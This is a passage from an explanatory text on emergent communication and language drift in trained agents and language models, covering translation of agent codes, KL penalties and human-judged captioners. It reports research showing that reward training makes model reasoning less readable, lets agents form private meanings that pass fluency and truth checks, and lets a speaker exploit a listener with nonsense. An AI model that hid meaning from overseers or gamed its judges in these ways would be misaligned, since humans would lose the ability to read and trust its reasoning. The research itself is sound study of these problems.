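- in the *Inter-category* game, photographs from nine different categories other than giraffes, though their contents may overlap (a cycling scene and a tennis scene both contain people);
- in the *Supercategory* game, photographs from the same broad group, such as cows and other animals;
- in the *Category* game, other photographs of giraffes.

After training, the researchers collected the messages and gave them to a translation system designed by Chronopoulou, Stojanovski and Fraser (2020), in *Reusing a Pretrained Language Model on Languages with Limited Corpora*. It works like this:

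1. Start from a language model already trained on a large amount of English.
2. Add the agents' symbols to its vocabulary and continue training it on both the messages and English captions. Each symbol gets a list of numbers in the same space as the English words, known as a shared embedding space.
3. Take a sentence in either language, shuffle, delete or blank out some of its words, and train the model to restore it. This step, called denoising, teaches the model what ordinary sentences in each language look like.
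4. Translate a caption into the code, however badly, and train the model to recover the original caption from the result. Do the same starting from the agents' messages. This is back-translation. The model always has a genuine sentence to aim for, so its translations can improve from round to round.

The English side consisted of about 592,000 MSCOCO captions, averaging 10.5 words each. The training data did not pair captions with messages, but both sets of text described the same collection of photographs, so subjects such as buses and giraffes came up about as often in one as in the other. This similarity matters because Chronopoulou and colleagues report that unsupervised systems score close to zero when the two collections of text are not large, of good quality and comparable.

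Back-translation alone can't determine what the messages mean. If the model swaps cats and dogs in both directions, translating messages about cats into captions about dogs and captions about dogs into messages about cats, every round trip still returns the original message or caption. The three-object game had six winning codes for the same reason. To get the meanings right, the model has to use patterns the two languages share, such as how often a scene occurs and which things appear together. Messages of six symbols, many of them repeats, contain few such patterns.

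### Which codes translated best

Levy and colleagues scored translations in several ways. BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many words and short word sequences a translation shares with a reference. They used the best match among the five captions. CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, measures how well a text fits the picture. Real captions scored 0.29 on CLIP.

| Messages from | Target found among ten | Bits per message | BLEU | CLIP |
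|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-category game | 78% | 7.7 | 9.2 | 0.191 |
| Category game | 71% | 6.8 | 7.4 | 0.180 |
| Random game | 80% | 7.8 | 6.9 | 0.183 |
| Supercategory game | 77% | 9.3 | 6.1 | 0.176 |
| Untrained agents | 14% | 14.3 | 0.07 | 0.151 |
| People writing in Chinese | – | – | 5.7 | – |

The codes from all four games translated far better than the random messages of untrained agents, but even the best game got less than a third of the way from the random messages to real captions on CLIP. The differences between games on CLIP are smaller than their margins of error, so the ranking depends on the word-overlap measures, on which the Inter-category game clearly leads.

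Levy and colleagues had expected harder games to produce more detailed messages that would be easier to translate. The Supercategory game produced the most varied messages, but they were the hardest to translate. In the Category game, where every picture showed a giraffe, the agents used fewer symbols. The researchers suspect that the agents relied on low-level features such as camera angle, background or object size. Their messages were more predictable, which made them easier to translate. The researchers suggest that telling different categories apart in the Inter-category game pushes agents towards the concepts that captions name.

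Codes whose messages matched concepts more closely got better translations. Codes in which single symbols or positions stood for single attributes got worse translations, which is surprising because a person would find such codes easier to learn. These patterns come from only about a dozen codes, three per game.

### Fluent English that the code never meant

The English itself reads well. These examples come from the 1,000 best-scoring translations, so they flatter the system:

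| Message (without end marker) | What a person wrote | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| 44, 53, 53, 53, 53, 53 | two men playing a video game | "Two men are playing a video game together." |
| 13, 60, 44, 40, 40, 40 | a white table with a laptop and another monitor | "A table with a laptop and a mouse." |
| 56, 25, 25, 9, 9, 9 | a red and white double-decker bus | "A blue and white bus driving down a street." |
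| 17, 19, 23, 23, 7, 7 | a dog on a bed with a stuffed animal | "A child sitting on a bed with a stuffed animal." |

There is no mouse in the second picture. Levy and colleagues think the model had seen captions of a narrow range of lengths, so it sometimes added unrelated details to fill out a translation.

The messages also carry too little information to account for the detail in the translations. A code with 7.7 bits per message carries about as much information as one with 200 equally likely messages. Any further detail has to come from the translation model's training on captions. A reader can't tell from the English sentence whether the bus is blue because the model mistranslated a symbol for red or because the code has no symbol for colour and the model added a colour itself.

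The Chinese test is useful because the meaning of the source is known. Levy and colleagues trained the same system on about 30,000 Chinese captions to see how well it handled a real language. It translated a sentence about two zebras strolling on grassland as "A herd of elephants walking across a lush green field." The researchers found it encouraging that the Chinese scores were similar to the agents' scores, but a system with such scores can still get the animal wrong.

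The comparison with untrained agents doesn't settle the question either. None of the word sequences in the translations of their messages appeared in the training captions, so the system was not writing ordinary captions for random messages. A better comparison would be with fluent captions attached to the wrong pictures, which would share some words with the references by chance because captions follow a few patterns ("a man on a...", "a group of people..."). This only requires shuffling the translations among the pictures and scoring them again, but Levy and colleagues don't report it.

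The paper does report a check that bypasses the translator. It used photographs that showed a single concept and labelled each message with the concept it most often accompanied. This gave an F1 score of 0.64, where 1 would be perfect, across 12 broad categories. One category accounted for more than half of the pictures for 67% of messages, but for more than 90% of the pictures for only 23% of messages. The code therefore carries information about categories, which supports the general subject of a translation better than its details.

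### Catching a wrong translation

For future work, Levy and colleagues suggest translating a message into English and back into the code, then using the listener to measure how much of the original survives. This would reveal lost information but miss consistent mistakes, because a translator that swaps cats and dogs in both directions would still give the listener the right message.

Putting a person in the listener's place would reveal the swap, because someone who reads "dog" will pick the dog. If people found the target from the English about as often as the trained listener does from the code, the translation would have kept most of the information the listener uses. But the distractors would have to be chosen carefully. The invented mouse wouldn't lead anyone to the wrong picture if the others showed buses and beaches, so exposing it would require a second picture of a laptop, with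 a mouse beside it. Levy and colleagues did not run a test with people.

Another check is to write messages in the code and see whether an agent responds as expected. Mul, Bouchacourt and Bruni (2019), in *Mastering emergent language*, did this with a guide that sent two-symbol messages to a learner moving around a grid. They worked out which messages went with which actions, then sent the learner 500 messages of their own in place of the guide's. The learner did what they expected 76% of the time on one level and 72% on another. They also got it to turn on the spot and to move in a wider circle. Some of the failures may not be misreadings, because the learner could also see the room, where random instructions often made no sense. With only nine possible messages, each closely tied to an action, this code was much easier to work out than one for photographs.

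### Extracting rules instead of sentences

A program that lists rules, instead of writing sentences, has less room to invent. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* describes one that needs the messages and a list of properties for each picture:

1. Group the messages by one property, such as whether both shapes in the picture are filled.
2. In each group, find the positions where every message has the same symbol.
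3. If several positions vary together, treat them as a unit.
4. Discard positions that hold the same symbol throughout the language, since they distinguish nothing.

The researchers tried ASRD on agents that described drawings of two shapes. Each shape was a circle, a square, a filled circle, a filled square, or a cross, and the second shape stood in one of four positions relative to the first. In one configuration, messages had ten symbols, but seven of them never changed. ASRD recovered six patterns from the other three. For example, if both shapes were filled but different, the three symbols were 10, 10, 10, so the message showed that the shapes were filled but not which was which.

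No pattern indicated how the shapes were arranged, which helps explain why the listeners found the target only 23.5% of the time. A fluent translator trained on captions such as "a circle above a square" might well have included an arrangement in its translation anyway.

Failing to find a rule is weaker evidence than finding one, because the search for constant positions is strict. The arithmetic code in the previous section, for example, conveys colour perfectly, but its messages for red things share no symbol in either position, so this search would find no word for red.

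On photographs of people, animals and round objects, agents using the same kind of network won about 95% of their games, but their messages had less structure for the program to find. For one speaker, each rule matched an entire message to a single value, such as skateboarding, so the rules formed a codebook with no smaller parts to learn. The program also can only report properties that someone has listed for it.

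Boldt and Mortensen tested their word-finding program on artificial languages with known answers. It beat the alternatives they tried, but its accuracy fell most when there were few messages, when words of several symbols overlapped, or when meanings did not split neatly into parts. The last two are common in agents' codes. On English captions, most of the program's strongest pairs were right, but some weaker ones matched "sink" with toothbrushes and "bride" with a dining table and a tie. Those things appear together in photographs, and a researcher working with an unfamiliar code could not easily tell such an association from a meaning.

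### Codes with no English counterpart

Sometimes no correct short translation exists. Andreas and colleagues illustrate this with two languages for three shapes. One has a name for each shape, and the other has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. Suppose the shapes are a large triangle, a large hexagon and a small octagon, and the listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small". The word "hexagon" then has two possible translations:

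| Translation | What the listener believes | Which lever the listener pulls |
|---|---|---|
| "many" | hexagon or octagon, equally likely | a guess |
| "few" | triangle | "large", which is correct |

"Few" wins the game by making the listener believe something false, while "many" is vague but true. Training a translator only for success in the game would therefore favor "few". Andreas and colleagues chose to match beliefs instead because they wanted people to understand the agents, not just act on their messages.

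Comparative symbols, such as one that means roughly "the lighter one", pose the same problem. Captions describe what is in a picture and rarely compare it with another, so a translator trained on captions will translate such a symbol as some noun, and the resulting sentence won't show that the noun fits poorly. Belief matching also has to choose a phrase, but it scores how badly each phrase matches the symbol, and a high score for even the best phrase is a sign that the translation may be poor.

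The translation also depends on which human descriptions are used. Andreas and colleagues showed that belief matching can find the right phrase even if only a few people use it, as long as their strategy matches the agent's. For instance, if an agent tells colours apart by lightness, the translator can pick up phrases from the few people who do the same, even though most people name the hue. Descriptions from people who played the agents' game with the same pairs of pictures are more likely to include such phrases than captions written for one picture at a time.

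## Pretrained translators whose English changes under reward

Researchers can start with agents that already know a human language instead of translating a code after agents have invented it. But further training for reward changes the form or meaning of that language, a change known as language drift. Drift has the same cause as the unreadable codes of the three-object game. Pretrained agents start with English, but the reward gives them no incentive to preserve it.

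### From French to German by way of English

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) designed a game in which drift is easy to measure. The speaker translates a French sentence into English, and the listener, who sees only the English, translates it into German.

Lee and colleagues first trained each translator separately on human translations of TED talks. They then trained the two together on about 30,000 photo captions that exist in all three languages. The speaker learned by REINFORCE, and its reward was the log-probability that the listener gave to the correct German caption. The listener learned from the correct German by ordinary supervised training.

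The English captions were not used in this training, so Lee and colleagues could check the speaker's English against them. They scored both languages with BLEU, which measures word overlap on a scale from 0 to 100. They also had to limit each English message to the length of the French sentence, because the training did not encourage the speaker to stop and it kept repeating the same word.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
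|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the listener trained, speaker frozen | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both trained, translation reward only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Translation reward and picture matching | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Translation reward and language-model score | 25.1 | 27.7 |
| Translation reward and both scores | 26.2 | 27.9 |

With the translation reward alone, the German score rose by 8.2 points and the English score fell by 14.8, more than half its original value. Most of the German gain didn't require any drift, since training the listener with a frozen speaker already gave 6.1 points. Letting the speaker change too added the other 2.1 points.

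For a caption about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the speaker sent "a old teaching black watching on the table", with "table" repeated five more times. The listener had learned to translate this into German that described an older man in a black shirt looking at the table, even though the message doesn't mention a man.

Some words changed meaning outright. In one run, the speaker used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 test captions whose English version contained "child", although nothing in the training data linked the two words. The listener translated "punk" as *Kind*, the German for child, but a person reading the English would have looked for the wrong picture.

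### Scoring fluency and content

Lee and colleagues added two terms to the speaker's reward. Together they give:

R = log p<sub>B</sub>(German | English) + β<sub>LM</sub> log p<sub>LM</sub>(English) + β<sub>G</sub> log p<sub>G</sub>(picture | English)

The first term is the translation reward. The second is a score from a language model trained on ordinary English, which measures how likely the message is as English. The third is a score from a model trained to match pictures with captions, which measures how well the message fits the photograph that the caption describes. The two β values set how much each score counts.

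The language model never sees the French sentence or the photograph, so it can't tell whether a fluent message is true. In an invented example, the photograph shows a child sitting on a rock, and the listener has come to understand "punk" slightly better than "child". All the scores are logarithms of probabilities, so the best is the one closest to zero. β<sub>LM</sub> is 0.1 and β<sub>G</sub> is 1:

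| Message | Translation reward | Language-model score | Picture score | Translation + language model | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a child sitting on a rock" | −6 | −14 | −1 | −7.4 | **−8.4** |
| "a punk sitting on a rock" | −5 | −15 | −4 | **−6.5** | −10.5 |
| "punk punk rock rock rock" | **−4** | −40 | −4 | −8.0 | −12.0 |

The translation reward alone favours the word list. Adding the language model makes the speaker write a proper sentence, but about a punk. The speaker writes about the child only when the reward also depends on the picture.

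The real results follow this pattern, though most of the recovery came from the language model. Trained on photo captions, it restored 12.7 of the 14.8 points that the English had lost, and picture matching added another 1.2. Language models trained on captions worked best, so part of the recovery may come from learning the style of captions.

BLEU understates what the pictures contributed. Lee and colleagues also counted how often the speaker produced the words in the human English version, using sentences from TED talks:

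| Reward | "to" | Verbs | Adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 22% | 17% | 32% |
| With language-model score | 55% | 18% | 21% |
| With both scores | 62% | 26% | 33% |

The language model brought back the small grammatical words but made the speaker worse at adjectives, because it favours common words whatever the sentence is about. One speaker trained this way began adding quotation marks, which are frequent in the language model's training text but rare in captions. Picture matching restored the adjectives and improved the verbs. Lee and colleagues still found a few swaps like "punk" when they used only the language model score, but none when they used both scores.

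Both scores also improved the German, probably because they narrowed the enormous range of messages the speaker could try. But the method needs a photograph for every sentence, and a photograph can only correct words for things visible in it.

### Human examples before play

Another way to keep a language from drifting is to continue using human examples during training. Lowe and colleagues call this family of methods supervised self-play. They compared schedules of supervised learning and self-play, and asked how best to use a limited number of human examples.

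In one of Lowe and colleagues' games, a speaker described an object with six properties of ten values each, and a listener had to rebuild it. The target language had one word for each of the 60 values. Lowe and colleagues varied how many examples of this language the agents saw before playing and how many they saw afterwards. The agents needed the fewest examples to reach 95% accuracy when they saw all of them before playing. The same order worked best in a game with photographs and 10,000 English captions. This counts against the common plan of letting a language emerge first and teaching the agents English later.

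Agents are pretrained on human examples partly because agents starting from nothing may never begin to communicate. If the speaker's messages are meaningless, the listener does best to ignore them, and then the speaker gains nothing by changing them. Pretraining gets the pair past this point.

An emergent language can also be a poor basis for learning a human one, even if it is perfectly regular. Lowe and colleagues wrote 50 artificial languages with the same structure as the target language, changing only the word order and which word stood for which value. Because it first had to unlearn the wrong words, an agent trained on these languages needed three times as many examples to reach 95% accuracy as an agent trained on 50 pairs that had begun with the target language.

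Starting with human examples doesn't prevent later drift, so the agents must return to them. Lowe and colleagues describe the target language as one that agrees with the human examples and lets the agents win the game. Freezing the speaker during some or all of play also helped slightly in the photograph game, presumably because a frozen speaker can't drift.

### Seeded iterated learning

Returning to human examples ties the agents to a fixed collection, which may be small or only loosely related to the task. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, generate new examples from the agents themselves. In the translation game, their method works like this:

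1. Copy the current pair, called the students, to make a pair of teachers.
2. Let the teachers play for reward for 4,000 steps. Their English drifts a little.
3. Have the teacher speaker translate French sentences into English.
4. Train the student speaker to imitate these translations, but only for 200 steps.
5. Train the student listener for 300 steps to understand the new student speaker, which stays frozen.
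6. Start again from step 1 with the new students.

The idea comes from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the last. The students, like the newcomers in Cogswell and colleagues' experiment, should pick up regular habits more easily than odd ones, so a short period of imitation should pass on what the teachers learned about the task and lose some of their strange English. The students start with the previous students' weights, which come from human data, and this is the "seed" in the name.

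Lu and colleagues replayed the French–English–German game with newly trained translators and compared their method with supervised self-play, in which a weight sets how much the human examples count. Besides BLEU, they measured how improbable a language model found the English, and how often a picture-matching model could use it to pick the right photograph out of 20:

| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU | Improbability of the English (lower is better) | Right photograph found |
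|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 15.7 | 29.4 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Reward only | 27.1 | 14.5 | 5.33 | 9.7% |
| Supervised self-play, weight 0.1 | 27.4 | 19.2 | 4.05 | 13.6% |
| Supervised self-play, weight 1 | 27.4 | 29.7 | 2.59 | 23.7% |
| Supervised self-play, weight 5 | 24.6 | 30.8 | 2.51 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.3 | 29.4 | 2.15 | 21.7% |

Seeded iterated learning produced the best German and the most fluent English, and it used no human examples after pretraining. But its lead over supervised self-play with a weight of 1 is small, and the self-play English was slightly better for identifying the photographs. The photograph test is also crude, because guessing would be right 5% of the time and even the English from before the game led to the right photograph in only about a fifth of cases.

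There is good evidence that the imitation step keeps the English from drifting. In most rounds, a language model assigned higher probability to the student's English than to the English of the teacher the student had just imitated. When Lu and colleagues stopped the method after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with reward alone, the English score fell sharply while the German score kept improving.

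They also asked 22 people to choose between pairs of English translations. When the participants could see the French sentence, they preferred translations from seeded iterated learning to those from the speaker before the game 60% of the time. When they could not see it, they preferred the translations from before the game 59% of the time. Neither preference was statistically significant. The participants clearly rejected translations from the speaker trained with reward alone, and nearly always preferred the captions people had written.

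The remedies kept the English from getting much worse, but it wasn't good to begin with. The speaker originally described a man in a harness climbing a rock wall as "a man named after a rock man", and after seeded iterated learning as "a man that the datawall of the datad". In another caption, both remedies changed "her violin" to "his violin", though the violin was a woman's.

A follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), combines supervised self-play with seeded iterated learning to reduce a weakness of each. The first can collapse late in training, and the second produces a model that predicts human-written text less well.

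### Charging for distance from the starting language

People who train large language models by reinforcement often use a more direct remedy, the KL penalty. It charges the model for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy saved before reinforcement began. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective, which the training tries to make as large as possible:

average of [ r(x, y) − β KL(π<sub>θ</sub>(· | x) ‖ π<sub>ref</sub>(· | x)) ]

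Here x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward, π<sub>θ</sub> the model in training, π<sub>ref</sub> the reference model and β the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Andreas and colleagues used to compare beliefs. In practice, programs often estimate it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time:

charge for token t ≈ β × [log π<sub>θ</sub>(y<sub>t</sub> | x, y<sub><t</sub>) − log π<sub>ref</sub>(y<sub>t</sub> | x, y<sub><t</sub>)]

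Suppose that, for the French word *enfant*, the reference model writes "child" 99% of the time and "punk" 1% of the time. After some training, the speaker writes "punk" 60% of the time and "child" 40%. The divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.60/0.01) + 0.4 × ln(0.40/0.99), or about 2.1. This drift improves the training objective if it adds more than 0.21 in reward per use of the word when β is 0.1, or more than 2.1 when β is 1. The penalty therefore discourages drift but doesn't forbid it, and it discourages useful changes as well as harmful ones.

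Lu and colleagues point out that the other remedies are close relatives of this one. The divergence of a model P from a reference Q splits into two parts:

KL(P ‖ Q) = −(entropy of P) − average over P of log Q

Reducing it therefore means raising the score of the model's output under Q, as Lee's language-model reward does, while keeping that output varied. Swapping P and Q, with Q standing for human text, gives ordinary supervised training on human examples.

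When Lu and colleagues tried the full penalty in the translation game, it did worse than reward alone in both German and English, mainly because its entropy part encouraged variety. Without that part, the penalty did better than reward alone, but the English still drifted more than with seeded iterated learning. Their reference was a language model of captions that did not see the French sentence. A copy of the original speaker would have seen *enfant* and given "punk" a low probability, so the result is weak evidence about the penalty in its usual form. Researchers have also applied the penalty to models that describe activations in English.

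### Reasoning that other models find harder to follow

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If training rewards only the answer, the reasoning is an unrewarded intermediate text, like the English between French and German. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, measured what happens to this reasoning in three small models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, using a set of school mathematics problems. They trained each model five times by reinforcement learning and five times by supervised learning on worked solutions.

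To test how readable the reasoning was, they cut it off at ten different points and had three other language models guess the final answer from each fragment, without seeing the problem. The last column compares the two kinds of training over all ten points, and a negative number means that the reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement:

| Model | Correct before training | After reinforcement | After supervised training | Difference in readability |
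|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

The figures before training count a correct first answer even if the model then went on writing more problems, as untrained models tend to do. Qwen mostly had to learn to stop after answering, while the other two had to learn how to solve the problems. Sullivan and Koller conclude that wording drifts when the task demands something new of the model. The results fit that conclusion, but they come from only one model that didn't drift and two that did, and these models differ in other ways.

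The gap for Llama and Gemma remained when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy. Even so, the test can't fully separate drift from bad reasoning. In one example, a model mixed up the price of a dog with the price of grooming it, which may reflect a new sense of "cost" or an ordinary mistake. The readers were small language models, not people.

Reinforcement changed the models differently from run to run. Llama and Gemma models from separate reinforcement runs understood each other's reasoning less well than models from separate supervised runs did. This resembles what happens in referential games, where pairs develop private codes.

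Larger models produce stranger wording. Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning without supervised examples of reasoning, whose developers found that its text was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. A penalty for mixing languages made the text more readable but lowered performance. They also cite a 2025 study in which Jose found unreadable passages in the reasoning of several leading models. Removing those passages made the models' answers considerably worse, so the models were evidently using them.

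Sullivan and Koller also proved that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, though they haven't tested this experimentally. The proof depends on a broad definition of drift that covers answers as well as reasoning. Under this definition, a model that always gave the right answer in perfect English would have drifted infinitely far, because people sometimes give other answers. The proof therefore doesn't show that keeping reasoning readable must reduce accuracy.

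### Do penalties hold the wording in place?

Most recent experiments with the KL penalty measure task scores, not wording. In *APO* (2025), a model that reasons about pictures learned faster without the penalty but later began to get worse, while the same model with the penalty kept improving and did better on general tests. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared a fixed penalty, one that weakens over time, and one that periodically replaces the reference with the latest version of the model. Replacing the reference gave the best results, but the penalty then limits how far the language can move between replacements but not its total movement.

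One recent experiment did look at the text. Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroHero*, trained small language models that write a short explanation before each action. One of their tasks was Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements to collect. During reinforcement they added a KL penalty to the explanation only, leaving the choice of action free, and periodically retrained the model on responses from a larger one. They then gave each version the same 64 prompts:

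| Model | Responses with a repeated action marker | Repeated four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement | 0% | 0.6% |
| Reinforcement only | 72% | 19.9% |
| Reinforcement, penalty and retraining | 3% | 0.5% |

Reinforcement alone produced the kind of repetition that Lee and colleagues saw in their translator. The unpenalised model had trained for almost twice as many steps as the penalised one, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit if repetition grows with training. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the retraining.

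At equal amounts of training, the two measures together raised the average number of achievements in Crafter from 14.3 to 15.4 and success in an online shopping task from 50% to 67%. But in a household task where the model had to ask questions, success fell from 93% to 83%. Sorokin and colleagues did not measure whether the explanations and questions kept their meaning, so a model could pass their repetition test and still use "punk" for "child".

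## Image captioners trained with a listener and judged by people

Lee and colleagues could check their translator's English against human captions, but word overlap doesn't show whether a person would understand a message. To test that, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, had people play the listener. Their speaker learned from human captions and from reward in a referential game, and they compared several ways of combining the two. The speaker wrote whole sentences, whereas people in the 2017 game had been given a single noun and found the target 68% of the time.

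### Two pictures of Mike and Jenny

The pictures came from Abstract Scenes, a collection of about 10,000 clip-art scenes in which two children, Mike and Jenny, play, camp or run into a bear. People had written about six captions for each scene. Each round had one target and one distractor, and the speaker earned 1 if the listener chose correctly and −1 if not. The researchers made two tests of 1,000 pairs each, an easy one and a difficult one in which the pictures were more similar.

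They first checked whether human captions were good enough to win the difficult test. When the speaker sent one of the target's captions at random, a human listener found the target in 81% of 50 rounds. When a human speaker could see both pictures and choose the caption, the listener succeeded 97% of the time. A true caption could therefore fail, because it might fit both pictures, but the available captions nearly always included one that worked.

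### Three ways to combine captions and reward

All the combined speakers relied on an image captioner, a network that had learned from the human captions to describe one picture in English.

The simplest method was reward finetuning. The captioner first learned from captions, then played the game, and REINFORCE adjusted its weights according to the listener's choices. The captioner took only the target picture as input, so it could learn about distractors only through the reward. One version also penalized KL divergence from the original captioner.

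In multi-task learning, the speaker learns from captions and from the game at the same time:

loss = game loss + λ<sub>s</sub> × captioning loss

The researchers tried λ<sub>s</sub> = 0.1 and λ<sub>s</sub> = 1. The training resembles the 2017 experiment, which also mixed lessons and play, but it uses full captions instead of nouns.

The third method, which was new, is a reward-learned reranker. It lets the reward choose among sentences without changing how the captioner writes them:

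1. Train the captioner on human captions, then freeze it.
2. For each target, draw 20 captions from the captioner.
3. Give each caption a score that depends on both pictures, using a small additional network.
4. Send one of the 20 according to the scores, and let the reward adjust only the small network.

The researchers tried two ways of scoring. In the "product of experts", the small network rates each caption directly, and the speaker can multiply the rating by the captioner's own probability for that caption. In the "noisy channel", the small network estimates how a listener would react:

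score(caption) ∝ p(target | caption, both pictures) × p(caption | target picture)

In an invented example, the target shows Mike in a hat with a ball, and the distractor shows Mike in a hat with a kite. The captioner has produced three different captions:

| Caption | Captioner's probability | Estimated chance that the listener picks the target | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mike is wearing a hat" | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
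| "Mike is holding a ball" | 0.35 | 0.95 | **0.33** |
| "Jenny is holding a ball" | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The captioner alone would favour the first caption, which fits both pictures. The estimate of the listener's choice doesn't distinguish the second caption from the third, which names the wrong child. The product of the two scores is highest for the second caption.

### What people understood

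The researchers collected 400 human judgements for each speaker on the difficult pairs. They mixed the messages of similar speakers within a session so that people couldn't get used to one speaker's habits. They don't report how many people took part or how they recruited them.

The table gives the share of rounds in which each kind of listener found the target. The "joint" listener was trained together with the speaker. The "fixed" listener was trained on human captions, each chosen because it shared the fewest words with the distractor's captions, and its weights were then frozen.

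| Speaker | Joint listener | Fixed listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only, no English | 98% | – | 50% |
| Captions only | 77% | 73% | 78% |
| Captions, then reward | 82% | 63% | 62% |
| The same with a KL penalty | 79% | 77% | 69% |
| Captions and reward together (λ<sub>s</sub> = 0.1) | 94% | 71% | 71% |
| Reranker, product of experts (rating only) | 92% | 81% | 81% |
| Reranker, noisy channel | 83% | 84% | 86% |
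| Human captions picked by the rule | 73% | 82% | 87% |

People did no better than guessing with messages from the speaker that learned from reward alone. More surprisingly, every method that let the reward change the captioner's weights produced messages that people understood less well than the plain captioner's. The noisy-channel reranker was the only speaker without access to human captions at test time that did significantly better than the plain captioner. With 400 judgements, the margin of error is about four points, so the other reranker's 81% could be due to chance.

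The joint listener's score predicted people's performance poorly. The speaker trained on captions and reward together won 94% of its rounds with its own listener but only 71% with people, while the noisy-channel reranker won 83% with its own listener and 86% with people. The fixed listener's choices predicted people's choices much better.

When the rerankers chose among the human captions instead of the captioner's, people found the target 93% of the time with the product of experts and 88% with the noisy channel. However, a reranker can only choose from the captions it is given, and Lazaridou and colleagues warn that a general language model, less closely tied to the picture, might not produce a suitable one among its samples.

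### Three kinds of drift

Lazaridou and colleagues used these results to distinguish three kinds of language drift.

In *structural drift*, the message stops being proper English. After reward finetuning without the KL penalty, one message began "it is camping camping" and kept repeating "camping". A language-model score like Lee's detects this. The average log-probability of a message was −8.6 for the plain captioner, −442 after finetuning without the penalty, and −11.8 after finetuning with it.

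In *semantic drift*, the English is fluent but no longer describes the picture. One reranker sent "the tent is in the tree" when the tent was on the ground, apparently using "tree" to mean the ground. A captioning model that sees the target can catch some of these errors, as picture matching did for Lee and colleagues.

In *pragmatic drift*, the message can be fluent and true, but the listener interprets it differently than a person would. In one test round the speaker sent "Mike has a hat". Mike had a hat in both pictures, so a person could only guess, but the trained listener picked the right one. The researchers suggest that the sentence had taken on a private meaning between the agents, perhaps that Mike's hat was yellow or that the target had darker pixels.

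To isolate this kind of drift, the researchers had a reranker choose only among the human captions of the target, so that every message was proper English and true. They then let the game change more and more of the agents. The listener was learning in all three cases:

| Parts that also learned from the game | Joint listener | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reranker | 88% | 92% |
| Reranker and speaker's vision network | 92% | 90% |
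| Reranker and both vision networks | 96% | 88% |

The agents got better at communicating with each other, while people did slightly worse. The agents' improvement is informative because the available captions stayed the same throughout.

The agents can do this because the choice of caption carries information beyond the caption's meaning. Choosing among five true captions can convey up to 2.3 bits, and a game with two pictures needs only one bit. For instance, the speaker could mention the hat when the target is the darker picture and the ball when it is the lighter one. This is the comparative code of the 2017 game, written in English sentences. Checks of fluency and truth can't detect it because every sentence passes both. The only sign of it is the gap between the trained listener's success and people's, and measuring that gap requires people or a good substitute for them.

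### A listener that cannot adapt

A speaker and a listener can develop a private meaning for a sentence only if both are learning. Suppose the speaker happens to send "Mike has a hat" when the target is the darker picture, and the listener guesses right. The speaker's update makes it more likely to send that sentence for dark pictures, and the listener's update makes it more likely to choose the darker picture when it reads the sentence. Each change makes the other more likely to be rewarded, and after enough rounds the sentence means "the darker one" to both of them.

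If the listener is frozen, the second update never happens. "Mike has a hat" leaves the listener at 50% however often the speaker sends it, so the speaker gets a higher reward by mentioning something the listener already associates with the target. Likewise, the speaker could win the three-object game only with the English code if the listener always gave "apple", "car" and "dog" their English meanings.

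Lazaridou and colleagues tested this by retraining four speakers with the fixed listener as the source of reward:

| Speaker | People, after training with joint listener | People, after training with fixed listener |
|---|---|---|
| Captions, then reward with KL penalty | 69% | 75% |
| Captions and reward together (λ<sub>s</sub> = 0.1) | 71% | 68% |
| Reranker, product of experts (rating only) | 81% | 86% |
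| Reranker, noisy channel | 86% | 87% |

People understood three of the four speakers better after training with the fixed listener, by one to six points. But they still understood the finetuned captioner no better than the plain captioner (75% against 78%). In this experiment, not using the reward to update the captioner's weights mattered more than keeping the listener fixed.

A frozen listener can't form new agreements with the speaker, but the speaker can still exploit mistakes the listener already makes. *Calibrate your listeners!* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a listener that had learned to pick one of three coloured shapes from descriptions such as "blue circle". The speaker started without any English and learned only from this listener's choices. When the speaker could use only the 15 words found in the descriptions, a new listener that had learned from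 other examples picked the right shape 80% of the time.

When the speaker could use about 51,000 words and word fragments, it won 94% of new games with the listener it had trained with but 36% with a new listener, where guessing would win 33%. Only 1% of what it sent was words from the descriptions. This happened because the listener made confident choices although it had never seen most of the words it was reading, and the speaker found the nonsense that produced the right choice.

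The remedy was to train the speaker with up to 30 frozen listeners and average their judgements. All of them understood "blue circle", but they disagreed about nonsense, so nonsense no longer helped the speaker. With 30 listeners, 48% of the speaker's words came from the descriptions, though half of what it sent was still irrelevant. Its accuracy with new listeners nearly matched its accuracy in training.

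### A captioner rewarded by CLIP

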